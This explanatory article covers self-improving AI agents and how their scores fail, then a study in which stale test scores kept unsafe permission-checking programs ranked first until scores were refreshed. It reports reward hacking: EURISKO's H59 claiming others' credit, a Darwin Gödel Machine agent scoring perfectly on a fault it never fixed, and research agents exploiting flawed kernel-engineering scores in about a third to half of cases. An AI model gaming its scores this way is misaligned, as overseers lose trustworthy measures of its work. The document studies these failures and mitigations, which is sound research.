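Self-improving programs have gamed their scores since EURISKO's heuristic H59, which took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. More recently, an agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score for correcting one of its own faults without correcting it. Hyperagents keeps the evaluator fixed, partly to guard against such gaming.

Overfitting, a milder problem in which an agent does better on the tasks that guided the search than on others, is probably more common. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent overfitted, but its ability still roughly doubled, so selection by score was useful in this case.

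Self-improvement does not always increase gaming of the score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows a line of agents that rewrote the code around their model. The researchers tested three of these agents on 38 cases in kernel engineering, the writing of fast low-level routines, and measured how often they exploited a flawed score instead of doing the work. The search had not used such tasks to select agents. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for a later one and 32% for the latest. It was also 39% for an agent designed by people.

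These results count against the idea that selection by score must make agents less honest. The designers tried to prevent gaming by separating the score that an agent works to improve from the one that decides which agents survive. But the experiment does not show which rewrites reduced the gaming, or how much the separation helped. The sample is also small, so the drop from 39% to 32% amounts to only three test cases, and the latest agent still gamed the score in about a third of all cases.

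### When old scores keep unsafe programs

A measure can also fail because the world changes after the test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (not the group that built the Darwin Gödel Machine) studied this problem in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026). They used language models to edit small programs that must check permissions before acting, such as opening a file or using a tool. In most runs, the models tried to make the programs more efficient while keeping them correct. A separate record showed what each program did, so a program could not pass by refusing every request.

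In one example, a program checks its permission before every action. An edited version saves the answer and checks again only when its access token changes. The edited version uses fewer resources and passes all the tests. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which somebody else can withdraw without changing the token. The edited program keeps acting after it has lost permission. The original program is still safe, because it checks every time.

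Zhang and colleagues made changes of this kind partway through 48 runs, which used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive, together with parts of a similar program called OpenEvolve. In 22 runs, the old scores kept an unsafe program in first place even though the archive contained a correct alternative. In some runs it was still there after 100 edits.

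The researchers then continued the same runs using either the old scores or scores recomputed under the new tests. The table shows the programs selected after 60 edits, along with results on independent tests not used in selection.

| Scores used | Unsafe | Fully correct | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
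| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

The programs that were neither unsafe nor fully correct had other faults, such as failing to complete permitted work. Refreshing the scores solved most of the problem, but the independent tests still found mistakes that the new tests had missed.

These programs' scores were accurate when the researchers recorded them, and the programs did not game them. But optimising for lower cost favoured removing checks that the tests did not yet require. The original program was safe later because it still had those checks. This fits Maier and colleagues' argument that optimisation sacrifices whatever the measure leaves out.

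The failure rate also depended heavily on the editing model. All 22 unsafe programs came from runs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor. In a related experiment, programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

Some systems can detect a failure without stopping it, because they keep the current program running when every proposed replacement fails the tests, even if the current program has failed them too. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 unsafe programs to repair. All of GPT's proposals failed for six programs, and all of Claude's failed for eight. The usual rule of keeping the current program left an unsafe program in use in all 14 cases. Returning to the original program made all 14 safe.

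The choice of which version to edit next also mattered. In another test, with three other models and 42 unsafe programs, 14 programs were still unsafe after six rounds when the model kept editing the current version, but only one was when it edited the original instead. An archive is useful because it preserves a good starting point for repairs, provided the system checks old versions again before using them.

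Self-improvement was still beneficial with these precautions in place. In the main study, Zhang and colleagues compared 288 sets of matched runs, each lasting 12 generations. One method tested every new program in full. Another, "validated rollback", returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests, or paused if there was none. Both ended with fully correct programs that needed on average over 43% fewer resources to run than the originals. This figure excludes the resources used for testing, so a program that ran only a few times might not make up for them.

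The experiments used small, controlled tasks, and every program was originally correct under the initial rules. The researchers supplied the new rules and tests as soon as permissions changed. In ordinary use, somebody would first have to notice that the old tests no longer covered what mattered, and an unsafe program could keep running in the meantime.
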